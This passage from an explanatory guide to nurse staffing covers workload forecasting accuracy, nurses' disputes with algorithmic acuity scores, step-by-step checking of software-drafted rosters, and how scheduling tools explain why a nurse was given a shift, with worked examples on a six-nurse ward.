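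Forecasting future workload is harder than scoring today's patients. McMahon and colleagues predicted workload 72 hours ahead on eight wards with an average error of 21.2 per cent, compared with 28.3 per cent from assuming that the current shift's workload would continue. The model detected only 403 of 1,646 increases of at least 360 minutes, but three in four of the increases it predicted did occur. A warning from such a model is therefore worth acting on, but the lack of one is little evidence that workload won't rise. Forecasting is difficult partly because patients come and go. On one neurosurgical ward, only 27 per cent were still there 72 hours later.

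Even a short forecast can leave much of the variation in workload unexplained. Hasselgård, Stafseth and Kirkevold (2024), in *Nursing Workload Prediction for Upcoming Shifts*, used one shift's workload scores to predict the next shift's in a Norwegian intensive care unit. The prediction accounted for 55 to 67 per cent of the variation.

An average forecast error of 21 per cent is nearly as large as the 25 per cent effect of the capacity assumption in the worked example. Forecasts can be too high or too low, whereas assuming 480 minutes of care per nurse underestimates the need on every shift.

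### When nurses disagree with the score

National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, surveyed its members between 18 January and 4 March 2024 and received more than 2,300 responses. Half said their employer used algorithms to work out patients' acuity from electronic records and predict the nursing hours they would need. Of those nurses, 69 per cent said the computer's score did not match their own assessment.

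The union has an interest in the result, since it was calling for an immediate pause on AI in health care and its affiliates were negotiating contracts that covered the technology. Members with complaints may also have been more likely to respond. The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026) describes the finding as the share of nurses whose assessment had "at some point" disagreed with a computer's prediction. By that measure, a nurse who disagreed once in a year counts the same as one who disagrees every day. The survey is good evidence that disagreement is widespread, but the 69 per cent figure does not measure how often the predictions were wrong. It also does not show how often the scores were too low, although a vice president of the union said that this happened daily.

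Becker's Hospital Review's *'I don't ever trust Epic to be correct'* includes replies from several of the organizations nurses had criticised. Epic, which makes the record software, said in its quoted reply that nurses' input was central to its development work, but did not address the accuracy of acuity scores. Kaiser Permanente said it made sure that AI tools' results were correct and unbiased, and that AI did not replace human assessment. Keck Medicine of USC, a Los Angeles health system whose nurses had threatened to picket over Oracle Health's acuity software, said that a registered nurse ultimately determines a patient's acuity. Oracle Health did not respond.

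Kaiser Permanente said in its bargaining statement that Epic Acuity "accurately reflects the care provided". Craig Cedotal, a children's cancer nurse at Kaiser, complained to the union that the score was "more a snapshot of what we've done" than a measure of what the ward needed. He gave the example of the hours nurses spend preparing and double-checking chemotherapy before a child arrives. Kaiser and Cedotal describe the score in much the same way, as a record of care already given, but they disagree about whether it is a good basis for staffing.

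Nurses can't record care they had no time to give. In the worked example, nine nurses who take their breaks can provide only 3,456 minutes of care, whatever the patients need. If the system learns from such shifts, it may forecast 3,456 minutes next time. Dividing that by 480 gives 7.2, so the ward would get eight nurses instead of nine. McMahon and colleagues acknowledge that their model predicts recorded workload, which may differ from the work patients required.

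Kaiser has offered nurse representatives paid time to review the new system and discuss whether it needs an oversight committee. But it told The Markup that it does not share specific information about its internal technology, so outsiders cannot easily check the accuracy claim. Staff on a ward with access to its own records can check more than outsiders can.

### Checking the forecast against the ward's records

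The ward should first compare past forecasts with what happened. It needs the version of each forecast that was used to set staffing, because many systems update their predictions until the shift begins. If a manager changed the figure, the log should keep both versions. Three months of records cover about 270 shifts on a ward with three shifts a day. The ward can calculate the forecasts' average error and compare it with that of a simple guess, such as the workload on the same shift a week earlier. A forecast that is no more accurate than the guess isn't worth paying for. Rollwagen and colleagues' prototype shows last month's forecasts beside the actual demand, though a plain table may work better, since planners in their study often misread the prototype's display of uncertainty.

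The ward next checks whether the forecast tends to miss in one direction. Suppose two systems each miss by 432 minutes a shift on a ward that always needs 4,320. The first is too high on five shifts out of ten and too low on the other five, while the second is too low on all ten. Both have an average error of 10 per cent, but over ten shifts the second falls short by 4,320 minutes, a whole shift's worth of care. To detect this, the ward subtracts the forecast from the actual workload on each shift and averages the results, keeping the minus signs. An average well above zero means the forecast tends to be too low.

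Busy days need a separate error calculation, because an average error close to zero can hide errors on those days. Meredith and colleagues' model had almost no overall bias but underestimated the need when workload was high. *Nursing workload, nurse staffing methodologies and tools*, a research review, found that staffing tools generally target average demand, even though some days are far heavier than the rest.

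If a ward tests its forecast on the shifts that turned out busiest, almost any forecast will look too low, because those are the shifts on which something unexpected happened. To test the forecast itself, the ward should pick the shifts with the highest forecasts and see whether the actual workload was even higher. The shifts that turned out busiest can help the ward decide how many nurses to have on call, because they show how many extra nurses it would have needed at short notice.

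Missing and late entries can distort both the forecast and the record used to test it. Meredith and colleagues had to leave out 32 per cent of ward assessments because the number of patients rated didn't match the number on the ward. In Griffiths and colleagues' study, staff on several wards reversed yes and no on some staffing questions, apparently because of a mistake in their training. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *California nurses protest ‘untested’ AI as it proliferates in health care* (2024) reports a nurse's concern that delays in charting can affect staffing on the next shift.

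A ward can test for late charting by saving the score when the system uses it, then recalculating it the next day from the completed record. If the second score is regularly higher, the system is setting staffing before it has all the information. The gap is likely to be widest after busy shifts, when nurses have the least time to chart. The ward should also compare the number of patients scored with the number in its beds, and look for a sudden change in the share of patients in any one group. Such a change could come from sicker patients, new training or a new habit of rating patients higher.

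The last comparison is between the system's figure and the judgement of the nurse in charge on the day. The nurse should write down how many staff the shift needs before seeing the system's figure, because it could influence the answer. At the end of the shift, the nurse can answer the questions Griffiths and colleagues used, which ask whether there were enough staff for good care, whether necessary care was left undone, and whether staff missed breaks because the shift was short-staffed. It is also useful to add a sentence on the reason, since one patient who needs constant supervision can occupy a nurse for a whole shift, and the Safer Nursing Care Tool does not count such patients directly.

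UCLA Health's *Nurses’ feedback drives evolution of workload acuity tool* describes a yearly check of this kind with bedside nurses. The tool matched their assessments 98 per cent of the time in the first year and just under 90 per cent in a later one, both above the hospital's target of 80 per cent. Ida Anderson, a director of nursing there, says the mismatches matter more than the score because they show what to fix. She took the lower figure as a sign that nurses had thought of other things to include in the tool.

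Nurses can also be wrong, and one who wants more colleagues may rate a shift as heavier than it was. The pattern over many shifts is more informative than any one disagreement. If several nurses in charge often report too few staff on shifts that the system counts as fully covered, and the forecast of care minutes has been about right, the ward should recheck how many minutes the system expects from each nurse.

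## Checking a draft roster before it is published

Once a ward has set how many nurses each shift needs, someone still has to check the roster that the software drafts. A roster for 30 nurses over 28 days has 840 cells. To find every day shift that follows a night shift, a reader has to compare each cell with the one before it, so checking that one rule takes 840 comparisons. A reader with a 90 per cent chance of spotting each fault will miss at least one in 41 per cent of drafts that contain five. *Roster Analyser SOP* (Miah, 2026) tells managers at East London NHS Foundation Trust (ELFT) to review the system's count of assignments and "not solely rely on visual confirmation of the roster".

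Software is better at counting, but someone who knows the ward has to judge whether the records are right and whether the resulting roster makes sense. Checking the records first matters because a wrong input can make every later check unreliable.

| Step | Work for software | Work for someone who knows the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the inputs | Compare the roster system with leave and staff records | Find out whether those records are right |
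| 2. List every relaxed rule | Print each breach with its nurse and date | Accept the breach or find a way round it |
| 3. Run a separate rule checker | Test every rule for every nurse | Keep the checker's rules up to date |
| 4. Check cover and skill mix | Count nurses and qualifications on each shift | Read the names |
| 5. Look for harmful patterns | Count short rests, runs of nights and long weeks | Decide which ones to change |
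| 6. Check the requests | List every request and its outcome | Look for requests that nobody entered |
| 7. Recheck after every edit | Repeat the counts and list the changed cells | Read the changes |

### Confirming the inputs

NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Nursing and midwifery e-rostering* (2019) includes a six-item checklist to complete before approving a roster. Most items are about records, such as whether leave and sickness hours are accurate and whether new starters are on the roster. The checklist also covers net hours, the running difference between the hours a nurse owes and the hours on the roster, which should not exceed one long shift. A larger gap may mean that a nurse has changed contract and the system still has the old one. The six items don't cover whether someone can take charge of each shift or whether anyone has too little rest. Both are in the guide's separate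 checklist for writing a rostering policy, so a manager who relies on the six items alone could miss them.

Whoever checks the draft needs to compare its leave dates with whatever the ward uses to agree leave. Miah explains that ELFT's system blocks approval of a roster while it contains unapproved absences. This is useful, but it can't catch leave that a manager agreed by email and never entered. One easy remedy is to send each nurse the leave dates in the system and ask for corrections before the software runs.

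For qualifications, NHS England and NHS Improvement's *E-rostering the clinical workforce* (2020) recommends regularly reconciling the staff record with the rostering system. But if one copies its data from the other, they will agree even when both are wrong. The manager should therefore check the few qualifications that matter most, such as authorisation to take charge at night, against the original certificate or with the assessor. These qualifications must also be valid on the day of the shift. The guidance also recommends publishing rosters at least six weeks ahead, so the last shift of a four-week roster is almost ten weeks away at publication, and an authorisation that is valid at publication may expire before that shift.

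The shifts staff actually worked on the previous roster also matter. In the six-nurse ward, if C took the last Sunday night in a late swap but the system still shows A, the optimiser can put C on Monday's day shift without detecting a rule violation. Nabeshima and colleagues include both past shifts and requests for the first week of the next roster in their model, so that problems at either end of the draft show up.

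### Relaxed rules and a separate rule checker

The software should list every hard constraint it has relaxed, and show an empty list if there are none. Otherwise a manager can't tell whether it relaxed nothing or failed to report what it relaxed. For each breach, the manager has to decide whether to accept it, borrow a nurse from another ward or ask someone to move a day off. If the same rule appears on the list every month, the ward may be short of staff or the rule may be unworkable there.

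The separate rule checker in step 3 is a validator like the one used in the rostering competition. Doctors in England already have one, *Check your rota*, from their trade union, the British Medical Association (BMA). It tests a resident doctor's rota against the rest and hours rules of the 2016 contract. According to the BMA, the doctor enters the shift pattern, the tool lists every rule it breaks, and the employer must then correct the breaches. A nursing ward would need a version with its own rules. In the intensive care unit at the University of Yamanashi Hospital, for example, nurses may work six days in a row, but new recruits only five.

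A roster can have far more rules than anyone could check from memory. *Enhancing Physician Satisfaction and Patient Safety Through an Artificial Intelligence–Driven Scheduling System* describes more than 400 rules for anaesthesiologists at Ochsner Health in the United States, each with its own penalty. The department presented the rules at meetings and shared them in a spreadsheet so that doctors could check whether the rules about themselves were right. A ward can test its checker by putting a few known faults into a copy of an old roster and seeing whether the checker finds them.

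A draft roster can pass its checks and still contain errors. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* claims that the optimiser in the Taiwanese hospital guaranteed 100 per cent compliance with its hard constraints, yet the scheduling error rate was 4.8 per cent, down from 18.3 per cent with manual rosters. If the guarantee held, the remaining errors must have come from elsewhere, such as wrong records, later edits or unwritten rules.

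### Cover and skill mix

Software can easily count the nurses on each shift and show who may take charge and which required skills are missing. The analyser Miah describes does this and also sums up the whole roster as a weather picture, from blue skies to thunderstorms. Managers should check the individual items behind the picture, because one night without a nurse in charge matters however good the other 27 nights are.

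Some shifts meet the numerical requirements even though no head nurse would accept them. Some wards at the Yamanashi hospital set a minimum number of nurses and a minimum total of skill points, and their system accepts a shift that meets either one. If a shift needs four nurses or 10 points, four novices with one point each will pass. The ward may have intended that, but somebody should check the four names before the roster is published. With three shifts a day, a 28-day roster has 84 sets of names, so the manager could start with nights and weekends, when fewer colleagues are available to help.

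Software also can't account for someone's recent return from a long illness unless a person enters it. Under the ELFT (2025) policy, line managers are responsible for safe staffing even if someone else produces the roster, so the ward remains responsible for noticing such cases.

### Patterns that no rule forbids

A roster can follow every written rule and still leave people exhausted. The Taiwanese system forbids a day shift straight after a night shift, which its developers say ensures at least 11 hours' rest. But the hospital also has evening shifts, and the published rule does not forbid a quick return from an evening shift to a day shift.

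A Norwegian trial suggests that rests of less than 11 hours between shifts are worth counting. *Shift Schedule With Fewer Short Daily Rest Periods and Sickness Absence* (Djupedal, Harris and colleagues, 2025) reports on 66 hospital units randomly assigned either to keep their usual schedules or to reduce these short rests. Among the 811 staff who worked at least 80 per cent of full time, the average number of short rests over six months fell from 18 to 9 in the units that changed, and from 18.3 to 17.5 in the others. Compared with the same five months a year earlier, sick days per person rose from 3.9 to 4.5 in the units that changed and from 2.6 to 5.4 in the others.

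The units that changed had started with more absence, so chance may explain part of the difference in how much absence increased, although adjusting for earlier absence gave similar results. The trial also had fewer than half the participants it needed. *Effects of a work schedule with abated quick returns*, on the same trial, found only a small improvement in insomnia among staff who completed the questionnaires. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but a program can count short rests in seconds. The units never managed to eliminate short rests, partly because of last-minute shift changes, so a count made before those changes would have been too low.

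Managers can't be expected to recognise every harmful pattern from experience. *Nurse rostering* (Booker, Mills and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 24 nurses who make rosters in three Australian hospitals. None had received training from their employer in designing safe shift patterns, and most assumed that a fatigue policy existed but didn't know what was in it. One said she couldn't keep track of how more than 50 staff were coping.

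It helps to check a draft roster against a written list of rules, and a ward can borrow an existing list. *Ageing shift workers’ sleep and working‐hour characteristics after implementing ergonomic shift‐scheduling rules* describes rules that became binding in Helsinki's health and social services in 2011. They allow at most 50 working hours in any seven days and at most five nights in a row, limit night shifts to 10 hours, and require at least two days off after nights. They also limit how often a morning shift can follow an evening one. A ward that can't adopt these rules as hard constraints can still have software count how often a draft breaks them.

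It is less clear whether checking a draft roster prevents injuries. Shiri, Turunen and colleagues (2023), in *The association between the use of shift schedule evaluation tool*, followed Finnish care workers whose ward heads could use a software tool to compare draft rosters with recommended working hours. Recorded use averaged 52 minutes a year, or about three minutes per three-week roster, though the software logged a session only if the ward head changed something. Injuries overall were no less common where ward heads used the tool. The odds of sprains, strains and dislocations were 12 per cent lower, but the reduction appeared in city services and not in hospital districts. The study compared many types of injury, so this one result could be due to chance.

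### Requests and edits

The software should list what each nurse requested, what the roster gives them, and which rule or competing request led to any refusal. The manager compares this list with messages and conversations, because a request that never reached the system won't appear as a refusal. The manager also checks that requests don't have a penalty weight of zero.

Shifts that staff request can still form a tiring pattern. Many of the nurses in Booker and colleagues' study thought that staff who choose their shifts should take responsibility for the resulting fatigue. One was concerned about fatigue but would still grant the shifts. Even when a nurse has a good reason to ask for four nights in a row, such as childcare, the manager should discuss the pattern with them before approving it.

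The BMA's *Managing rotas and duty rosters for resident doctors in England* combines its automatic checker with questions that need human judgement, such as whether nights and long shifts are evenly distributed and whether there is enough time for handover. Answering these questions usually leads to edits, and each edit can break a rule the roster previously met. The checker therefore has to run again on the final version, including any changes made by the second manager whose approval NHS guidance requires. ELFT's system reports the percentage of a roster changed since approval, so a manager can see that an earlier check may be out of date. Small edits help because repeated approval is a burden.

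### A year of drafts at the University of Yamanashi Hospital

The University of Yamanashi Hospital in Japan has about 620 beds and 760 nurses. Each of its 19 wards has its own roster, which the head nurse has traditionally made by hand. Nabeshima and colleagues began by showing the head nurses a standard set of scheduling rules for Japanese hospitals, then added missing rules and removed those the hospital didn't need.

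They next turned to obstetrics and gynaecology, where the requirements were particularly strict. Every four weeks for about a year, they generated a roster, the head nurse pointed out anything unacceptable or unnatural in it, and they corrected the rules.

The head nurses could explain many of their rules at the start, but others emerged only when a draft broke them, because nobody had needed to put them into words before. For example, a head nurse might not think to mention that two particular colleagues shouldn't share a night until a roster puts them together. Even after a year, Nabeshima and colleagues considered their model incomplete, and found that people often underestimate the work of reviewing a generated roster. They therefore built a web system in which head nurses can correct the parts they reject and keep the rest.

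The system's switch for relaxing hard constraints is normally off, and wards need it only when no roster can satisfy them all. Nabeshima and colleagues attribute these cases to planned absences, long-term illness and staffing requirements that head nurses had set too idealistically. Head nurses can correct the requirements themselves, but absences and illness may require more staff.

The team tested the system on 50 problems it generated to resemble the hospital's own, each with between 10 and 50 nurses and a 28-day roster. Requests filled 10 per cent of the cells and counted as hard constraints, as most requests do at the hospital. In 60 per cent of the problems, no roster could satisfy every rule. Because the problems were generated, this figure doesn't show how often real wards there need to relax constraints, and it would probably be lower at a hospital that treats requests as soft constraints.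 But it is high enough that a ward with similar rules should expect relaxed constraints in an ordinary month and read the list of them every time.

When Nabeshima and colleagues described the system in 2025, six wards were trying it. Head nurses reported less scheduling work. Other nurses said they worked with a wider range of colleagues and found it easier to ask for leave, because they no longer worried about making work for the head nurse. Most complaints were about the rules. Some nurses wanted to avoid particularly demanding shift patterns, and others wanted consecutive days off and night shifts shared more evenly.

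In response, the team added soft constraints that place weekly rest days next to requested leave and distribute workloads, weekends off and public holidays off more evenly. The system's developers reported these reactions themselves and gave no counts of errors or corrections, so there is no way to tell from the trial how much safer the rosters became. The trial does show that working nurses find faults that neither the head nurse nor the programmers had thought to prevent.

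### Rebuilding a roster with few changes

Suppose a manager has checked all 840 cells, found one fault and rerun the optimiser to fix it. If the new roster differs in eight cells, the manager can read those eight and use software to repeat the counts. If it differs in 300, most of the earlier reading is wasted. An ordinary optimiser's scoring does not favour the old roster, so it could exchange the complete rosters of two nurses with the same qualifications and no requests, changing up to 56 cells without altering the total score. After publication, each change may also mean asking a nurse to agree to a different shift.

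One solution is to add a penalty for every changed cell, but someone has to choose its weight. If the weight is too high, the optimiser will leave other problems unsolved to avoid changes, and if it is too low, changes will spread across the roster.

The Yamanashi system instead changes the order in which the program tries possible shifts. The head nurse can fix a cell to keep its shift, clear it so that the program starts afresh, or leave it alone. For each cell left alone, the program tries the existing shift first. It tries another only if the existing one conflicts with a rule or a fixed cell, or prevents a roster with a lower penalty. Most of these cells therefore tend to keep their shifts, but this isn't guaranteed.

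Sugimori, Inoue and colleagues (2024), in *Large Neighborhood Prioritized Search for Combinatorial Optimization with Answer Set Programming*, developed this method from an older one that clears part of a solution and freezes the rest. The older method can't fix a fault if the fix requires changing the frozen part, and it returns the same roster if nothing is cleared. With the newer method, a head nurse can add one new leave day without clearing anything and let the program find a similar roster that allows for it.

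Nabeshima and colleagues tested this by making a roster for each of their 50 problems and then adding 5 per cent more requested shifts. Within a 60-second limit, their method improved the rosters faster and with fewer changes than the change-penalty method. When the limit was an hour, the changes built up because the program regularly restarts and treats its latest roster as the one to preserve. A head nurse who wants few changes should stop the search once the roster has settled and compare the result with the last checked version.

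### Four faults in one week

This example uses the six-nurse ward to show what each step catches. The draft below covers the week after the earlier roster, and the same rules apply: two nurses work each day and one works each night, only A, B or C can be in charge at night, and nobody works a day shift straight after a night shift.

| Nurse | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
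| A | night | night | day | – | – | leave | day |
| B | day | day | night | night | – | leave | – |
| C | – | day | – | day | night | leave | night |
| D | – | – | – | – | day | day | day |
| E | day | – | – | day | – | day | – |
| F | – | – | day | – | day | night | – |

The draft roster contains three planted faults, plus a fourth that the automatic checker will miss. It might look ready at a glance because all 21 places have a name in them.

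| Fault | How it arose | Step that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| E works on Thursday despite approved leave | The manager agreed the leave by email and nobody entered it | 1. Confirm the inputs |
| F, who may not take charge, has Saturday night | A, B and C all have leave, so the optimiser relaxed the rule | 2. List every relaxed rule |
| A works Wednesday's day shift after Tuesday night | The head nurse moved the shift from D to A by hand | 3. Run a separate rule checker |
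| C takes charge on Friday and Sunday nights with a lapsed authorisation | The staff record still lists it as valid | 4. Read the names on each shift |

The rule checker would pass E's Thursday shift if nobody had entered the leave. It would also pass both of C's night shifts, because it uses the same staff record as the optimiser. Checking C's original certificate in step 1 would have revealed the problem. If the manager compared only the two computer systems, the problem would be caught only if someone reading the names in step 4 remembered that C missed the reassessment.

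For the two simple repairs, D takes E's Thursday shift and E takes A's Wednesday shift. For Saturday night, A agrees to move a day of leave and takes over from F. The rule no longer has to be relaxed, but there is a new fault because A is also on Sunday's day shift. This is found when the roster is rechecked, and F, now free on Saturday night, takes the Sunday shift.

C can keep both nights if the assessor renews C's authorisation before Friday. Otherwise A and B will have to share all seven nights. With the renewal, the corrected week breaks no hard constraint and has a penalty of 3 points, for A's third night. The correction changes only eight of the 42 cells, and B and C keep their draft shifts.

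The corrected roster still needs checking again for harmful patterns. C's Friday night shift ends on the morning of a leave day, so C will probably sleep through much of that day. D now works four days in a row, including a second full weekend in two weeks. Giving D's Saturday shift to F would change two more cells and leave F working both weekend days instead. The rule checker would pass either version, so the manager should ask D and F before choosing.

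## Asking why a shift was assigned

A nurse may wonder why they were given a particular shift even when the roster follows every rule. In a later week on the six-nurse ward, A has three nights, including Saturday, while B and C have two each. A asks the head nurse why, and the head nurse looks for the reason in the software. Whether the law entitles A to an answer is a separate question. Software can offer several kinds of explanation, and each lets A check something different.

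| Explanation | Question it answers | What a person can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule or penalty | What does this change improve? | Whether the named problem really gets smaller | Which other penalties rise, and why this nurse |
| Contrastive explanation | Why A and not C? | How much worse the alternative would be | Whether the penalty weights are right |
| Conflict set | Why can't all of these rules hold? | Which rules clash | Which rule to give up |
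| Feature attribution | Why did the model predict this figure? | Whether the prediction depends on sensible inputs | Which nurse gets the shift |

### The rule or penalty behind a change

The simplest explanation names the rule or penalty that a change affects. The prototype that Rollwagen and colleagues built suggests changes to an existing roster. A rule-based procedure tries changing one nurse's shift at a time and adds up the penalties for wrong staffing levels and broken rules. The screen shows the part of the penalty that falls the most beside each suggestion, such as "reduction of overstaffing". A planner can check this by counting the nurses on that shift before and after the change.

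An explanation that names only the largest penalty reduction can hide what got worse. Under the competition rules of Ceschia and colleagues, a schedule receives 30 penalty points when a nurse who should work both days of a weekend or neither works only one, and 10 for each unwanted shift. Suppose a change fixes one such weekend but gives two other nurses shifts they had asked not to work. The total falls by 10 points, and the label "complete weekend" is accurate but omits the two other nurses. A manager should therefore ask for the full list of penalties before and after the change, with the nurses' names.

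The label also doesn't explain why a particular nurse was chosen. If a shift has one nurse too many, sending any one of them home reduces the overstaffing by the same amount.

### Why A has Saturday night

The ward's rules and weights are the same as before. Refusing a requested day off adds 10 points, and each night beyond two adds 3. B has asked for Saturday off.

| Nurse | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Nights |
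|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | – | – | night | night | night | – | 3 |
| B | day | day | night | – | – | requested off | night | 2 |
| C | night | night | – | – | – | – | day | 2 |
| D | day | – | day | – | day | – | day | 0 |
| E | – | day | – | day | day | day | – | 0 |
| F | – | – | day | day | – | day | – | 0 |

The roster scores 3 points, all for A's third night. A contrastive explanation compares this roster with one in which someone else works Saturday night.

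| Who works Saturday night | Other change needed | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | 3 |
| B | None | 13 |
| C | A takes C's Sunday day shift | 3 |

A good answer to "why A and not B?" is that B would have to give up a requested day off, which adds 10 points. Rearranging the rest of the week can't bring the total below 13, because one of the three nurses always has to work a third night.

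"Why A and not C?" has no such answer, because the choice between A and C was a tie. C could work Saturday night if A took C's Sunday shift. C would have to give up that shift, since nobody may work a day shift straight after a night, and A could take it once free on Saturday night. The exchange changes four cells, keeps every rule and leaves the total at 3.

A roster without A's third night is just as good, so "This was the best roster" doesn't explain why A was given it. The program may have settled the tie by the order of names in the staff file or by a random number. The head nurse can settle it for better reasons, using two facts that the ward's weights leave out. A also had the third night in both earlier example weeks, and putting C on Saturday avoids anyone working three nights in a row, a pattern with high modelled fatigue in the Korean sleep-tracker study. C may have a good reason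 to refuse, so the head nurse should ask C first.

The answer also depends on who the software compares A with. If it compares A only with B, A gets a convincing reason and never learns about C. A nurse who asks "why me?" needs a comparison with everyone who could have worked the shift. The weights affect the answer too. If refused requests had a weight of 0, B would tie with A and C.

### Searching again with the opposite assignment

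A program can make such a comparison by forcing the alternative into the roster, searching again and checking which penalties appear. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) does this for an invented hospital schedule inspired by the system of Nabeshima and colleagues. The user picks a nurse, a date and a shift from a template, and the program adds the opposite of what happened as a hard constraint.

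Zelda, an invented nurse, prefers her weekly days off to begin on a Saturday. When the program forbids her day off on Saturday 3 February 2024, the schedule gets a 3-point penalty for breaking that preference, and the program gives this as the reason for her day off. Howard, another invented nurse, has no recorded preferences, and the example question is why he didn't get the day shift on 8 February. When the program forces him onto that shift, Yanni, who prefers days, gets a night shift instead, which also adds a 3-point penalty.

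The second search did not finish. When the solver stalls for five seconds, the program stops it and uses the latest roster it found. Merhout and Inclezan acknowledge that the choice of Yanni's preference was arbitrary, and the program adds a note that other schedules may break different policies. But the explanation above the note reads "all possible schedules would violate policies" if Howard worked that day shift. An unfinished search can't establish this, because the solver might have missed a roster that puts Howard on days with no penalty. Anyone who receives such an explanation would need to ask whether the search finished before relying on it.

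The wording of the explanations needs checking too. According to Zelda's, the scheduler "must" start her days off on a Saturday, although this is a soft constraint worth 3 points. In a survey of 12 people, nine said that each explanation made sense on first reading, and five wanted more information about Howard's. The survey didn't test whether respondents could tell a proven statement from an unproven one.

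### Checking single moves and swaps

Searching again can be slow on a large ward. *Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling* (Čyras, Letsios and colleagues, 2018) describes a quicker check for a simpler problem, in which each task goes to one nurse and the goal is for the last nurse to finish as early as possible. Every possible pairing of a nurse and a task is an "argument". Two arguments "attack" each other if they give the same task to different nurses. A schedule is a selection of these arguments.

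The attacks show mistakes in the selection. If two selected arguments attack each other, two nurses have the same task. If an argument was left out and no selected argument attacks it, nobody has its task. When a nurse is ill or lacks a skill, the program makes the forbidden pairing attack itself, so no valid schedule can include it. The program then reports the result in a template sentence, such as one stating that two nurses have the same task.

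To find inefficiencies, the program changes the attacks wherever moving one task, or swapping two, would let the busiest nurse finish sooner. In one example, a nurse has a one-hour task and a two-hour task, and a colleague has only a one-hour task. Moving the first nurse's one-hour task to the colleague cuts the longest working time from three hours to two.

Every optimal schedule passes this test, but so do some poor ones. Suppose one nurse has two five-hour tasks, for a ten-hour day, and another has four two-hour tasks, for an eight-hour day. No single move or one-for-one swap shortens the longer day. Exchanging one long task for two short ones would give both nurses nine hours, but the test doesn't include that exchange. The test also marks only changes that improve the schedule. A similar test of the six-nurse roster would correctly find no improvement, but A would not learn from it that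 C could have worked on Saturday at the same penalty.

In *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation*, Leigh, Letsios and colleagues (2025) extended the method to workers who travel between jobs and need particular skills and equipment. They tested it outside care, with 28 employees of Terranova, an Italian company that makes software for utilities. Participants repaired faulty schedules, half of them by hand and half with the tool. They answered 54 per cent of questions correctly by hand and 74 per cent with the tool, and the median time per question fell from 368 seconds to 71.

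The tool suggested changes as well as explaining them, so the explanations alone can't account for the gain. Leigh and colleagues also used the tool to judge whether a schedule was correct, although participants working by hand sometimes found better solutions than its first suggestions. The question with the worst results, which 29 per cent of respondents answered with a correct schedule, involved a job that needed two pieces of equipment held by different workers. The tool kept suggesting moving the job, but the answer was to move the equipment. A planner should know which changes an explanation tool considers, because the best one may not be among them.

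### Explaining a refused request by the requests that won

A worker whose request was refused may want to know whose request took priority. In *Explaining Preference-driven Schedules*, Pozanco, Mosca and colleagues (2022) present EXPRES, a method they tested on office desk assignments at the bank J.P. Morgan. The bank ranked employees' requests by type, with a minimum number of office days first, followed by meetings, days with a working group and preferred weekdays.

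In their example, an employee, Edith, wanted a desk on Thursday and didn't get one. EXPRES lists the five people who had desks that day and, for each assignment, looks for a granted request that ranked at least as high as Edith's. An integer program, a technique many optimisers also use, then picks one reason per desk, giving priority to the highest-ranked reasons. Edith learns that three desks went to people who needed their minimum number of days, one to somebody with a meeting and one to a member of a working group.

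If a granted request has the same rank as the refused one, Pozanco and colleagues take this as a sign that another equally good schedule would have granted the refused request. On the six-nurse ward, "no more than two nights" could count as a request from every nurse. Nurse A's request would be refused and nurse C's granted at the same rank, so the method could reveal the tie. But it doesn't build the other schedule, and it can miss a tie that depends on a chain of swaps. It also assumes that the schedule is optimal, so it can't be used to check the optimiser.

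A single refusal can have many valid explanations. In simulated problems with ten employees, EXPRES found about 20 on average and sometimes more than 250. The employer can therefore choose which true reason to give. Pozanco and colleagues suggest that when another employee's meeting is confidential, the explanation can mention that employee's working group instead. They also recommend removing names where privacy matters. On a ward where only three people can take charge at night, staff could probably still work out who was meant, so a head nurse should be careful about passing on private reasons such as a medical appointment.

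Ten J.P. Morgan staff who had made schedules with the bank's tool took about three minutes on average to write an explanation, and none of their explanations was complete and sound by the study's definitions. Another 28 employees then chose their three favourites from six explanations in each of two scenarios. The computed explanation with the highest-ranked reasons got the most votes in both, 22 and 23. But in the first scenario, 17 people also chose a human-written explanation that said only that too many team members had requested Thursday. Edith could not use that to check anything, so popularity is a poor guide to whether an explanation would help someone find a mistake.

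### Finding the rules that conflict

Sometimes the rules leave no choice. A conflict set is a group of rules that no roster can satisfy together, although dropping any one of them would make the rest satisfiable. It is useful when the optimiser reports that no roster exists, because a ward may have hundreds of rules and only a handful may be causing the problem.

One way to find a conflict set is to remove rules one at a time and search again after each removal. If the search still finds no roster, the removed rule wasn't needed for the conflict and stays out. If it finds one, the rule goes back in. The rules left at the end form a conflict set.

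In the earlier example, A was on leave all week and B and C were both away on Thursday. The conflict set has five members: A's leave, B's absence, C's absence, the rule that only these three may take charge at night, and the need for a nurse on Thursday night. It excludes rules about weekends or day shifts. The head nurse can now work from a short list, for example by asking B to change plans or borrowing a qualified nurse from another ward.

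To try the same method on A's third night, suppose the ward makes the two-night limit a hard constraint. The conflict set then contains the seven nights that need cover, the rule on who may take charge, and the limits for A, B and C. It includes the same limit for all three nurses, so it can't explain why A got the extra night.

Removing rules one by one doesn't always find the smallest set of conflicting rules, and testing them in a different order can produce a different set. A roster can also contain several separate conflicts, so solving one may reveal the next. Each search also has to finish, because running out of time doesn't prove that no roster exists.

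### What feature attribution explains

Feature attribution divides a model's prediction among its inputs. SHAP, a common method, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order, records how much each one changes the prediction, and averages each input's changes across the orders.

Suppose a model uses the number of patients and their acuity to predict how many minutes of care a ward will need. It predicts 300 minutes for a typical night on the six-nurse ward and 380 for this Saturday. For Saturday, it predicts 340 minutes given only the number of patients and 320 given only their acuity.

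| Order | Added by number of patients | Added by acuity |
|---|---|---|
| Patients first | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Acuity first | 60 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Average | 50 minutes | 30 minutes |

The number of patients therefore accounts for 50 of the extra 80 minutes in the model's estimate, and their acuity accounts for the other 30. A nurse can check whether this is plausible. If the ward has its usual number of patients that night, the 50 minutes may come from a wrong bed count. The breakdown shows how the model arrived at 380 minutes, but not whether that figure is accurate.

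The prediction and every number in the table would also stay the same if C replaced A, because the workload model has no input for the nurse's name. At 384 minutes of care per nurse, the ward needs one nurse on Saturday night, and the optimiser then chooses the nurse.

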